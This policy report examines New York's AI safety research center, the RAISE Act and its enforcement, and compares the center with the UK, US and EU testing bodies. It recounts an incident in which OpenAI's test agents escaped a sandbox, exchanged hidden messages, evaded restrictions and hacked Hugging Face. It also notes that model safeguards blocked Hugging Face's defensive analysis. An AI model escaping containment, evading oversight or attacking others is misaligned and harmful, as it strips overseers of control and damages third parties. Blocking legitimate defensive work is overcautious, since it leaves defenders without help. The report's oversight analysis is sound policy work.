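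Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, and the company connected its own agents to the attack a day later. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that some frontier models' safeguards, meant to stop attackers, had also blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use the models to analyze the attack, so it turned to an open-weight model.

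OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training, tightened its test environments and expanded its monitoring. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used and replaced its credentials. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that named the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

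The public learned much more about the incident over time. OpenAI (2026) described its test environment on July 21 as "highly isolated", and only the August account revealed that agents had been getting around the restrictions since May. On the day that account was published, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also published an independent investigation of the models' behavior. A researcher interviewed by Scientific American warned that other companies may have been less open about similar events.

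### Running dangerous tests at a university

The center's planned work on agents that escape their sandboxes carries the same kind of risk. Even if the center used a company's model, it would have to contain the agents itself, because the model would run on the company's servers but the agents would act through tools on the center's computers.

Even specialists at AISI had an accident with agents in July, and its engineers overlooked the router error in Zero Energy. AISI also reported that when it used AI models to search a copy of its research platform for weaknesses, it found a flaw that could have let an attacker impersonate other users. A university network with thousands of students and visiting researchers is harder to secure than a government institute's.

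Empire AI's machines are a poor place for the riskiest tests because researchers from ten institutions share them, and an escaped agent could reach other people's work before it reached the internet. The center would be safer running these tests on a small set of computers with no connection to anything else. Hacking tests need few chips if the model runs on its developer's servers, but the link to those servers would need very strict controls.

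The center should also give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't solve a task, and have someone watching who can stop a test without asking permission. Staff and students need to know whom to call when they see something odd. OpenAI had a professional security team and still took 11 days to raise the alarm after its agents were back in contact. A network of part-time affiliates could take longer, especially if a test ran over a weekend.

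## What does the RAISE Act require, and what is the center's part in enforcing it?

The RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model. The largest developers must also register, publish a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of risk. DIGIT receives the filings and can add rules, and the attorney general can sue. The Act does not mention the center. The center can advise DIGIT when the state asks, but it cannot demand a model, inspect a company, or impose a fine.

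### How the final text came about

The original Act was Senate Bill 6953-B, which the legislature passed in 2025. Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, identifies the amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 as Senate Bill 8828. According to the New York State Senate's text, that bill repealed the original article in full and replaced it with a new one. The rules in the 2025 bill therefore no longer apply.

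The Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, originally wanted AI companies to have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The final law kept only the safety plan and the disclosures, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

| Provision | Earlier version | Final Act |
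|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Third-party auditors check compliance, with annual reports to the attorney general | None; lawmakers dropped it before passage |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | None; lawmakers dropped it before passage |
| Unsafe models | No release if the developer finds an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
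| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fees | None | Large developers pay for the state's oversight |

Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The compromise took much of its wording from California's law but kept the original 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. Bores explained the missing whistleblower section by arguing that New York's labor law already covered most of the same conduct. In September 2026, the attorney general's office publicized a portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development, Spangler reported.

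The loss of the audit requirement matters most for the center. The requirement would have made every large developer let an outsider check whether it was following its plan. The center hopes to do some of that checking, though it has no legal right to.

### Which companies and which dangers the Act covers

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one and intends to use that many. The total includes later rounds of training that adjust the model's behavior. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 3 × 10^25 in later rounds would count, because its total is 1.1 × 10^26. The original Act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, but MultiState reports that the final version leaves them out.

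The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. That clearly includes a chatbot on sale to New Yorkers, but it may not include a model that a California company uses only on its own premises.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

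- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, so stolen or ruined data may count toward the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not. A hundred separate hacks that each did $20 million of damage wouldn't qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. The Act also excludes the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

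Much of what the center may study, such as privacy and manipulation, falls outside this definition. A finding that a chatbot leaks personal data might interest the attorney general under other laws, but it would rarely help DIGIT enforce the RAISE Act.

### What companies must publish and report

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | From January 1, 2027, with a review every year | The public |
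| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another schedule DIGIT accepts | DIGIT |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Disclosure statement and fee | Large frontier developers | By January 1, 2027, then at least every two years | DIGIT, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed |

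The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The company must publish the framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

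One of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The company must describe its approach but does not have to hire an outside tester, so it could arguably comply by explaining that it uses outsiders only in certain cases. Its transparency report must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part, which will at least let the public compare companies.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years. The original Act allowed the attorney general to read the unredacted safety plan. The final version has no such provision, so the state would need another way to get the full plan.

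A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The first report can be brief, but it must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too. DIGIT must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

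The disclosure statement filed through the registration portal identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the state's announcement names a company that the Act covers. DIGIT's published list will be the first official record of which companies are covered.

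### Fines, fees and new rules

The attorney general may seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large frontier developer risks these penalties if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks or its framework, or doesn't follow the framework. For a company that barely passes the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company broke the same promise with five models, a court might find one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or five, with penalties totaling up to $13 million.

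These penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers. For example, a well-funded start-up with few customers that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents within 72 hours, but the Act lists no penalty for failing to report them.

Section 1428(5) lets DIGIT impose some penalties itself, after notice and a hearing. It can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, and collect an amount equal to any unpaid fees. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, and the attorney general could also sue over the missing statement. The subsection applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. It presumably means a large developer's frontier model, but a company could contest a fine on the ground that the term is undefined.

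The fees cover DIGIT's cost of running the program, and large developers pay them in "pro rata" shares. The Act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. It is also unclear whether DIGIT could use this money to pay the center. The cost of administering the Act plausibly includes reviewing frameworks on DIGIT's behalf. If so, AI companies would be paying for some of the center's work, but the charge is compulsory, so no single company could withhold it to punish an unwelcome result.

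Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt any rules it needs to carry out the Act, and DIGIT may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. The Act's examples include further information after an incident and copies of safety frameworks. Rulemaking is the most likely source of stronger oversight without a new law. DIGIT could probably require a company to list every outside test of a model, with the dates, the kind of access and any limits on publication. Requiring a company to hand over a model for testing would be much harder, because that is not a reporting or publication requirement.

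### DIGIT, the attorney general and the center

According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Hochul announced DIGIT in the State of the State address on January 13, 2026, as an office that would oversee digital safety and technology governance in general. The Act refers only to "an office" within the Department of Financial Services. Marc Gilman, the deputy director, also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that department staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT in the following months.

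Attorney General Letitia James announced a second team on November 17, a week after the center's launch. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) will lead enforcement of the Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head the unit, which was still hiring when James announced it. *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) adds that the unit will also share its AI expertise with the rest of the office. New York's attorney general is elected separately from the governor, so Hochul can't order James to bring or drop a case.

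The center has the least defined part of the three bodies. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* reports that the center will work with DIGIT "at the state's request". Lawmakers introduced the amendments on January 6, 2026, before Hochul announced the center, which may explain why the Act gives it no role.

Under the Act, DIGIT could still use scientists to judge whether a framework is detailed enough to comply, check whether a company's summary of a risk assessment fits its published test results, or explain how serious a reported incident was. From January 2028, DIGIT must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, along with proposed changes to the Act. The center's findings could reach lawmakers through this report even if no company had broken the law.

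DIGIT and the center can both read the frameworks without requesting them, because California's law has required large developers to publish them since January 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the two states' framework requirements as identical, so the center could start comparing the frameworks now. However, the RAISE Act sets no standard for how safe a model must be. If the center concluded that a company's danger threshold was far too high, DIGIT could publish the criticism or recommend a change in the law, but the company would not have violated the Act.

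The Act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, and it exempts Empire AI altogether. This makes little difference for now, because Empire AI's two machines would need almost nine years to reach the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. The exemption could matter if the center's researchers retrained an open-weight model that had already passed the threshold, because it should spare them from filing a transparency report on the altered model.

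It also means that the center would probably have no duty under the Act to report an accident in its own research, such as an agent that escaped from a test, though the model's developer might. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul's signing memorandum addresses incidents with models that an unaffiliated third party had modified, and would let the developer describe the limits of its knowledge. The center could avoid a double standard by promising to report its own accidents to DIGIT within 72 hours.

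### From a test result to a court case

Suppose a company promises in its framework to release a model only if the safeguards fail on fewer than 1% of dangerous biology requests in the company's own tests. After the release, the center sends 1,000 such requests to the public product and gets 50 dangerous answers. The failure rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%.

This result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. The promise was about the company's tests, and the center may have used harder requests. Or the company may have met the 1% limit before release and then accidentally weakened the safeguards in an update. Someone has to see the company's records to find out.

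The center can't compel the company to produce them, so it would take the finding to DIGIT, which could ask the company about it and refer the matter to the attorney general. The Act directs DIGIT to consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general. It includes no such instruction for the center's findings, but it doesn't prevent DIGIT from passing them on, and the center could also publish them.

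The ASSET unit would then investigate. The RAISE Act gives the unit no special investigative powers, but it preserves the attorney general's powers under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law to subpoena records and seek court orders against repeated illegal or fraudulent conduct in business. The attorney general could sue the company for breaking its own framework if the records showed a 4% failure rate before release or no test at all, but not if they showed a fair test with a 0.5% failure rate.

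A case could also rest on what the company told the public. If it had called its safeguards highly effective, the center's result might be evidence that this was misleading. The Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A private warning from the center would weaken that defense, because the company would have a harder time showing that it was reasonable to repeat the claim after seeing good evidence against it.

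The center's evidence would need to withstand challenges from the company's lawyers. They would ask which version of the model the scientists tested, who graded the answers, and whether the team had changed its definition of a dangerous answer during testing. The scientists could answer most of these questions with a written test plan and complete logs. They might also have to testify and hand over their emails, which some academics may not have expected when they joined a research network.

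The framework is the weakest part of this chain because companies write their own, and a promise to "assess risks and apply appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break. A company that expects the center to test its numbers also has a reason to publish fewer of them. DIGIT's best response is to enforce the requirement that companies describe each subject in detail. If it did so strictly and early, with scientists to explain which details matter, the frameworks would contain specific claims that later test results could contradict.

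The Act doesn't require companies to give the center their models. But a company could let the center test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report, because the Act doesn't count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deploying it. The companies have shown little willingness to accept binding outside tests. 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, a Chinese-language news report, wrote that when representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before the New York City Council in October, none could promise to hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

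### May the center's scientists read confidential reports?

The incident reports and quarterly summaries would be among the most useful documents for the center, because they may describe models that nobody outside the company can test. The Act keeps them from the public by exempting them from New York's Freedom of Information Law. DIGIT must also take reasonable precautions to limit reports on internal use to "personnel authorized to know the information".

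DIGIT may send both kinds of document to "other governmental entities", a term the Act doesn't define. Binghamton University might qualify because it belongs to the state university system. Columbia and Cornell Tech, where the center's co-directors work, are private and almost certainly would not. On this reading, DIGIT could send a report to a scientist at Binghamton, but the scientist could not show it to either co-director.

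DIGIT could get around this by hiring a few named researchers as consultants and treating them as authorized personnel. The wording doesn't clearly forbid it, but a company could object that the term covers only the state's own staff. DIGIT should settle the question by rule before the first quarterly summaries arrive in 2027. It should also decide whether a scientist who reads a company's secret reports may publish research on that company's models. The simplest arrangement would be to have a small group that advises DIGIT in confidence and a separate, larger one that works from public information and publishes freely.

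The same provision allows DIGIT to share reports with other states. California already collects incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Narayan proposes that New York use a secure platform financial regulators already have, which would need no new legislation. This is sensible because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, and without sharing, each state will see only part of the record. But New York can exempt a report only from its own public records law, so DIGIT would need to know that another state's law also protects the report before sending it there.

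### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face hack?

The Act was not yet in effect in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The hack still helps show what the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident include.

| Kind of incident | Does the hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results | No. The hack has no known connection to any death or injury. |
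| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Almost certainly not. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion. |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt. |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly. |

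The deception category has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, and the agents' secret messages were not part of the design, so the exception probably wouldn't apply. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They used a shared company system to exchange messages and found a way onto the internet. A lawyer for the state could call this deception because the agents were evading restrictions that OpenAI believed were working. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that getting around a restriction isn't the same as lying to the company that set it.

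The state would also have to show that the behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The evidence for this is fairly good, since the agents cooperated to attack an outside company without human direction. But the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. If nobody had developed or run it even partly in New York, the Act wouldn't have applied to it.

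If the hack did qualify, the deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so it would have had until about July 23 to report, and it went public on July 21. In August, OpenAI revealed that agents had been getting around restrictions since May. The Act allows companies to amend a first report with later findings like this but doesn't require it. DIGIT could require such updates with a rule under section 1429.

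The state might have had a better case if OpenAI had promised effective containment in its framework. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that models will circumvent oversight inside the company, and a developer that doesn't follow its framework violates the Act even if nobody is hurt. That argument would also depend on how far the Act applies outside New York.

California has already run into these limits. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake. After the hack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

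California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under a general state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office had opened its investigation in September and later served a subpoena. The suit alleges that OpenAI officials told the office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the suit also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices.

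No court has yet tested these allegations. The suit suggests that New York's first major case over a runaway AI agent could also rest on an older consumer or business law. The center's scientists could be just as useful in such a case, because the attorney general would have to show what a careful company should have foreseen.

### Supporters and critics

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the sponsors' case that the Act "sets a new floor for AI safety" and argues that the time to prevent severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, may soon run out. Governor Hochul said in a statement quoted by CIO Dive that, by building on California's law, New York was creating "a unified benchmark among the country’s leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2026), a technology industry group, welcomed the plan for DIGIT as a source of clear and consistent rules.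 張 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had lobbied against the bill for a year, but that OpenAI and Anthropic later told The New York Times it was good to have similar laws in two large states.

Some critics find the Act burdensome. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls it "another unique state standard" in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. This is partly right, because New York sets a much shorter deadline for incident reports than California does and adds a registration duty and a fee. But the most demanding work, writing a framework and assessing each model against it, is the same in both states, so a company that complies with California's law has already done most of what New York requires.

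Others think the Act is too weak. Bot Mutiny objects that the public won't see the incident reports. DIGIT's yearly report will contain only combined, anonymous information, and with just a few large developers and perhaps a handful of incidents, it may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as those of a security flaw that a company hasn't yet fixed, but most of those reasons are temporary. DIGIT could consider a rule requiring companies to publish an account of each incident after a few months.

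MultiState expects safety advocates to press both New York and California to add third-party audits. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent audits of AI models' safety, StateScoop reported. Hochul has promised to look for ways to build on the RAISE Act. An audit requirement would do more for the center than higher fines, because companies would have to open their records and models to a qualified outsider, and the center could apply to be one.

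## How does the center compare with national AI safety institutes?

Like the UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, New York's center has no legal power over AI companies. Both institutes test unreleased models only because developers let them. Among the main public bodies that evaluate AI, only the European Union's AI Office can legally require a company to open its model to testers.

| | New York's center | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
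|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Announced January 2026, launched November 2026 | November 2023 | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | January 2024 |
| Legal basis | Unknown; no public charter | Part of a government department | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | A European Commission decision and the EU AI Act |
| Yearly budget | Unknown | £66 million | $10 million | Unknown |
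| Technical staff | Unknown; more than 80 scientists expected to take part | More than 100 | Unknown | Unknown; more than 125 staff of all kinds |
| Access to unreleased models | None known | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement with at least five developers | No general right |
| Power to compel testing | None | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Power to act on results | None; can advise DIGIT | None; can advise ministers | None; can advise other agencies | Can demand fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its provider |
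| Publication practice | Unknown; no results yet | Publishes many of its results | Still issues guidance, but stopped publishing reports on models in 2026 | Publishes guidance; practice on test results unclear |

The British figures and the EU staff count come from the two bodies' own 2025 descriptions, so both bodies may have grown since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives CAISI's budget and puts it at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

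By that measure, New York's center is not far behind Washington's. Its founding gift alone would provide $6 million a year if spread over five years. AISI is much larger, with roughly $800,000 a year for each technical employee, which also pays for computing, research grants and support staff. At that rate, $6 million would support seven or eight technical employees.

Besides testing models, the center plans to spend money on scientific uses of AI in fields such as medicine and infrastructure, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. Those projects may help attract good scientists, but they will compete with testing for money and attention.

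### What Britain gets by asking

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff need a developer's permission to test a model before release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security.

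At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several leading companies agreed to outside testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given AISI access to an unreleased model. Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. AISI had a prime minister's support and tens of millions of pounds, so New York's center should expect to wait longer for access.

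AISI now regularly gets early access to the most capable models. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since its specialists find flaws for free, and governments and customers take its judgment seriously. A company with a serious problem to hide would have less reason to give AISI access. Developers can also keep the testing period short, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lesson for New York is that skill can earn access without legal power. The center would do well to start with a few excellent tests on public models, to show companies that it can find problems they missed and keep the dangerous details secret.

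### Washington's center has lost its director and its public reports

CAISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). This fall it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump signed an executive order on September 29 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026), which probably explains the latest change.

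The 2025 reform changed the institute's tasks as well as its name. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists the new tasks, including identifying AI capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. CAISI must also assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Under its present mandate, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is still industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

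That testing depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include evaluations before release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Trump administration priorities. Five of the most important American developers have therefore promised the federal government a kind of access that none is known to have offered New York.

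CAISI has been less stable since then. It hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been its acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

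CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance, including advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring uplift. New York's scientists will find this guidance useful, but the public can't use it to learn which models are dangerous.

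Meanwhile, a second federal testing program has grown up around the intelligence agencies. Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a secret benchmark and sets a threshold.
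2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the voluntary framework for these tests. A month later the White House still had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The federal government may therefore be doing more testing than Hochul's remark that it "fails to act" suggests, while telling the public little about the results. The lack of public results is a better argument for New York's center than the claim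 that Washington is doing nothing.

### Europe can insist

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and helps it enforce the EU AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, the company that puts a model on the market. If the documents don't settle whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model. To do so, it can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

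The Commission can then require the provider to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

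The EU AI Act mostly exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no general right to examine a company's unreleased models. AISI has no legal right to test any model, but it often sees one before European officials could demand to see it. A regulator with both early access and legal power would be stronger than any of the four bodies.

The closest European counterpart to New York's center may be the AI Office's scientific panel. The panel has up to 60 experts, who keep their regular jobs, much as the center's scientists will. They must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. If they believe a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which can lead to an official evaluation.

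New York could copy much of this without a new law. DIGIT could promise to answer any formal warning from the center within, say, 30 days. It would then have to explain publicly why it did or didn't pursue the warning. The center could also publish its scientists' interests.

The Commission also buys outside expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help the AI Office evaluate dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Even the most powerful body has too few specialists on staff, so New York's center could be valuable to DIGIT without having any power itself.

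### Secret knowledge

Governments have unpublished information about weapons and cyberattacks that can help testers grade a model's answers. Suppose a model proposes an unusual way to break into a power company. A university scientist can check whether the method works on a test network, but an intelligence analyst may also know whether foreign hackers already use it and which companies are exposed to it. The analyst can therefore better judge how much the model would add to the danger.

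The national bodies can ask defense and intelligence agencies for help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review AISI's hardest test network. CAISI's 2025 mandate directs it to develop methods and run evaluations with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. New York's center has no known arrangement of this kind.

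Some universities run federally funded research centers that do classified work for the Defense Department, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists proposal, wants the department to appoint centers like these to check the NSA's standards. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

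Liu's proposal would give outside experts a role in federal testing, but New York's center is a poor fit for it. The research centers Liu names already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts. Their agreements also restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on AI developers for money. New York's scientists will be spread over many campuses, and some may have industry ties. In addition, many AI researchers at American universities are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a US security clearance.

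The center could ask for clearances for a handful of scientists, but they would have to be careful about what they published or discussed with colleagues. It would probably do better to leave secret benchmarks to the federal government and build public ones. Scientists don't need classified information to study most of the risks on its list. They can study whether agents escape from a sandbox, or how easily users get around a model's safeguards, with public information and a good laboratory.

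### The case for a state center

Hochul mainly argues that the public should not have to take companies' word that their products are safe. Secunda says the center can test systems independently and "give public officials evidence they can use", according to Slashdot, quoting Politico. In 2025, a group that advised California's governor on frontier AI, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, also recommended third-party assessments to check what developers report about themselves.

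These arguments support outside testing in general. A state center needs a further justification, since companies already face outside testers in Washington and London.

The center's best justification is that federal priorities can change quickly. Within a year and a half, a new administration had rewritten CAISI's mandate and renegotiated its agreements, and CAISI later stopped publishing reports on models. New York doesn't need the White House's permission to publish test results, and a governor's priorities are unlikely to change at the same time as a president's. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. A state center could provide such experts, but only if its scientists are free to publish findings that the governor dislikes.

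AISI already gives American officials a second opinion, which makes one from New York's center less necessary. But AISI answers to British ministers, who have their own reasons to stay on good terms with American technology companies and the US government. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a duty to help New York enforce its law.

The center's clearest advantage over CAISI and AISI is its link to that law. If a test suggests that a company has broken its own safety framework, DIGIT and the attorney general can investigate. A developer may fix a problem that CAISI finds, but if it refuses, CAISI has no law of its own to enforce.

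Academic openness is another advantage. University scientists build careers on published work and usually describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. In 2024, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave AI agents 15 known software flaws to exploit. An agent using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, but only 7% without it. The team needed no special access to show that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws it was told about than at finding them.

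Even that team withheld its instructions to the agent at OpenAI's request, but it offered them to researchers who asked. New York's center will often have to choose between publishing such details and sharing them only on request.

The center can also work somewhat like a car safety agency. ABC News contrasts AI testing with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars and publishes the data. The agency buys many of its test cars from dealers, so it doesn't depend on manufacturers to lend them. The center can likewise pay for an ordinary account and test the product New Yorkers use. However, an AI company can change its model overnight or close the tester's account, whereas a carmaker can't take back a car it has sold.

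### The case against

The most practical objection to the center is that it may repeat work others do better. AISI has far more money and years of experience, and it gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. If the center spends its first years building similar tools and running similar tests, the public will learn little from it.

Some repetition in testing is useful because one team can catch flaws that another misses. If each team independently has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, one team would miss it 40% of the time, two would both miss it 16% of the time, and three would all miss it about 6% of the time. But teams that use the same benchmark and instructions will tend to miss the same flaws, so a second team might add almost nothing. The center should therefore choose different methods from AISI's and CAISI's, such as mathematical proofs and studies of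 how agents behave in groups, which its leaders know or want to study.

Developers also have a fair complaint about the number of testers. Each one needs accounts, technical help and perhaps a version of the model with weaker safeguards, and each could leak secrets. If every tester had a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, ten testers together would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. A company might accept New York's center and still worry that other states would demand the same access.

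OpenAI has asked federal policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That doesn't mean it opposes state testing, but a company with national products has good reasons to prefer one strong federal tester to many state ones. The company could give one team deep access and more time, and every state could use the results. This would probably be the better system if the federal tester had enough money, published its findings and was protected from political pressure. CAISI falls short of that today, with $10 million a year, no permanent director and no recent public reports on models.

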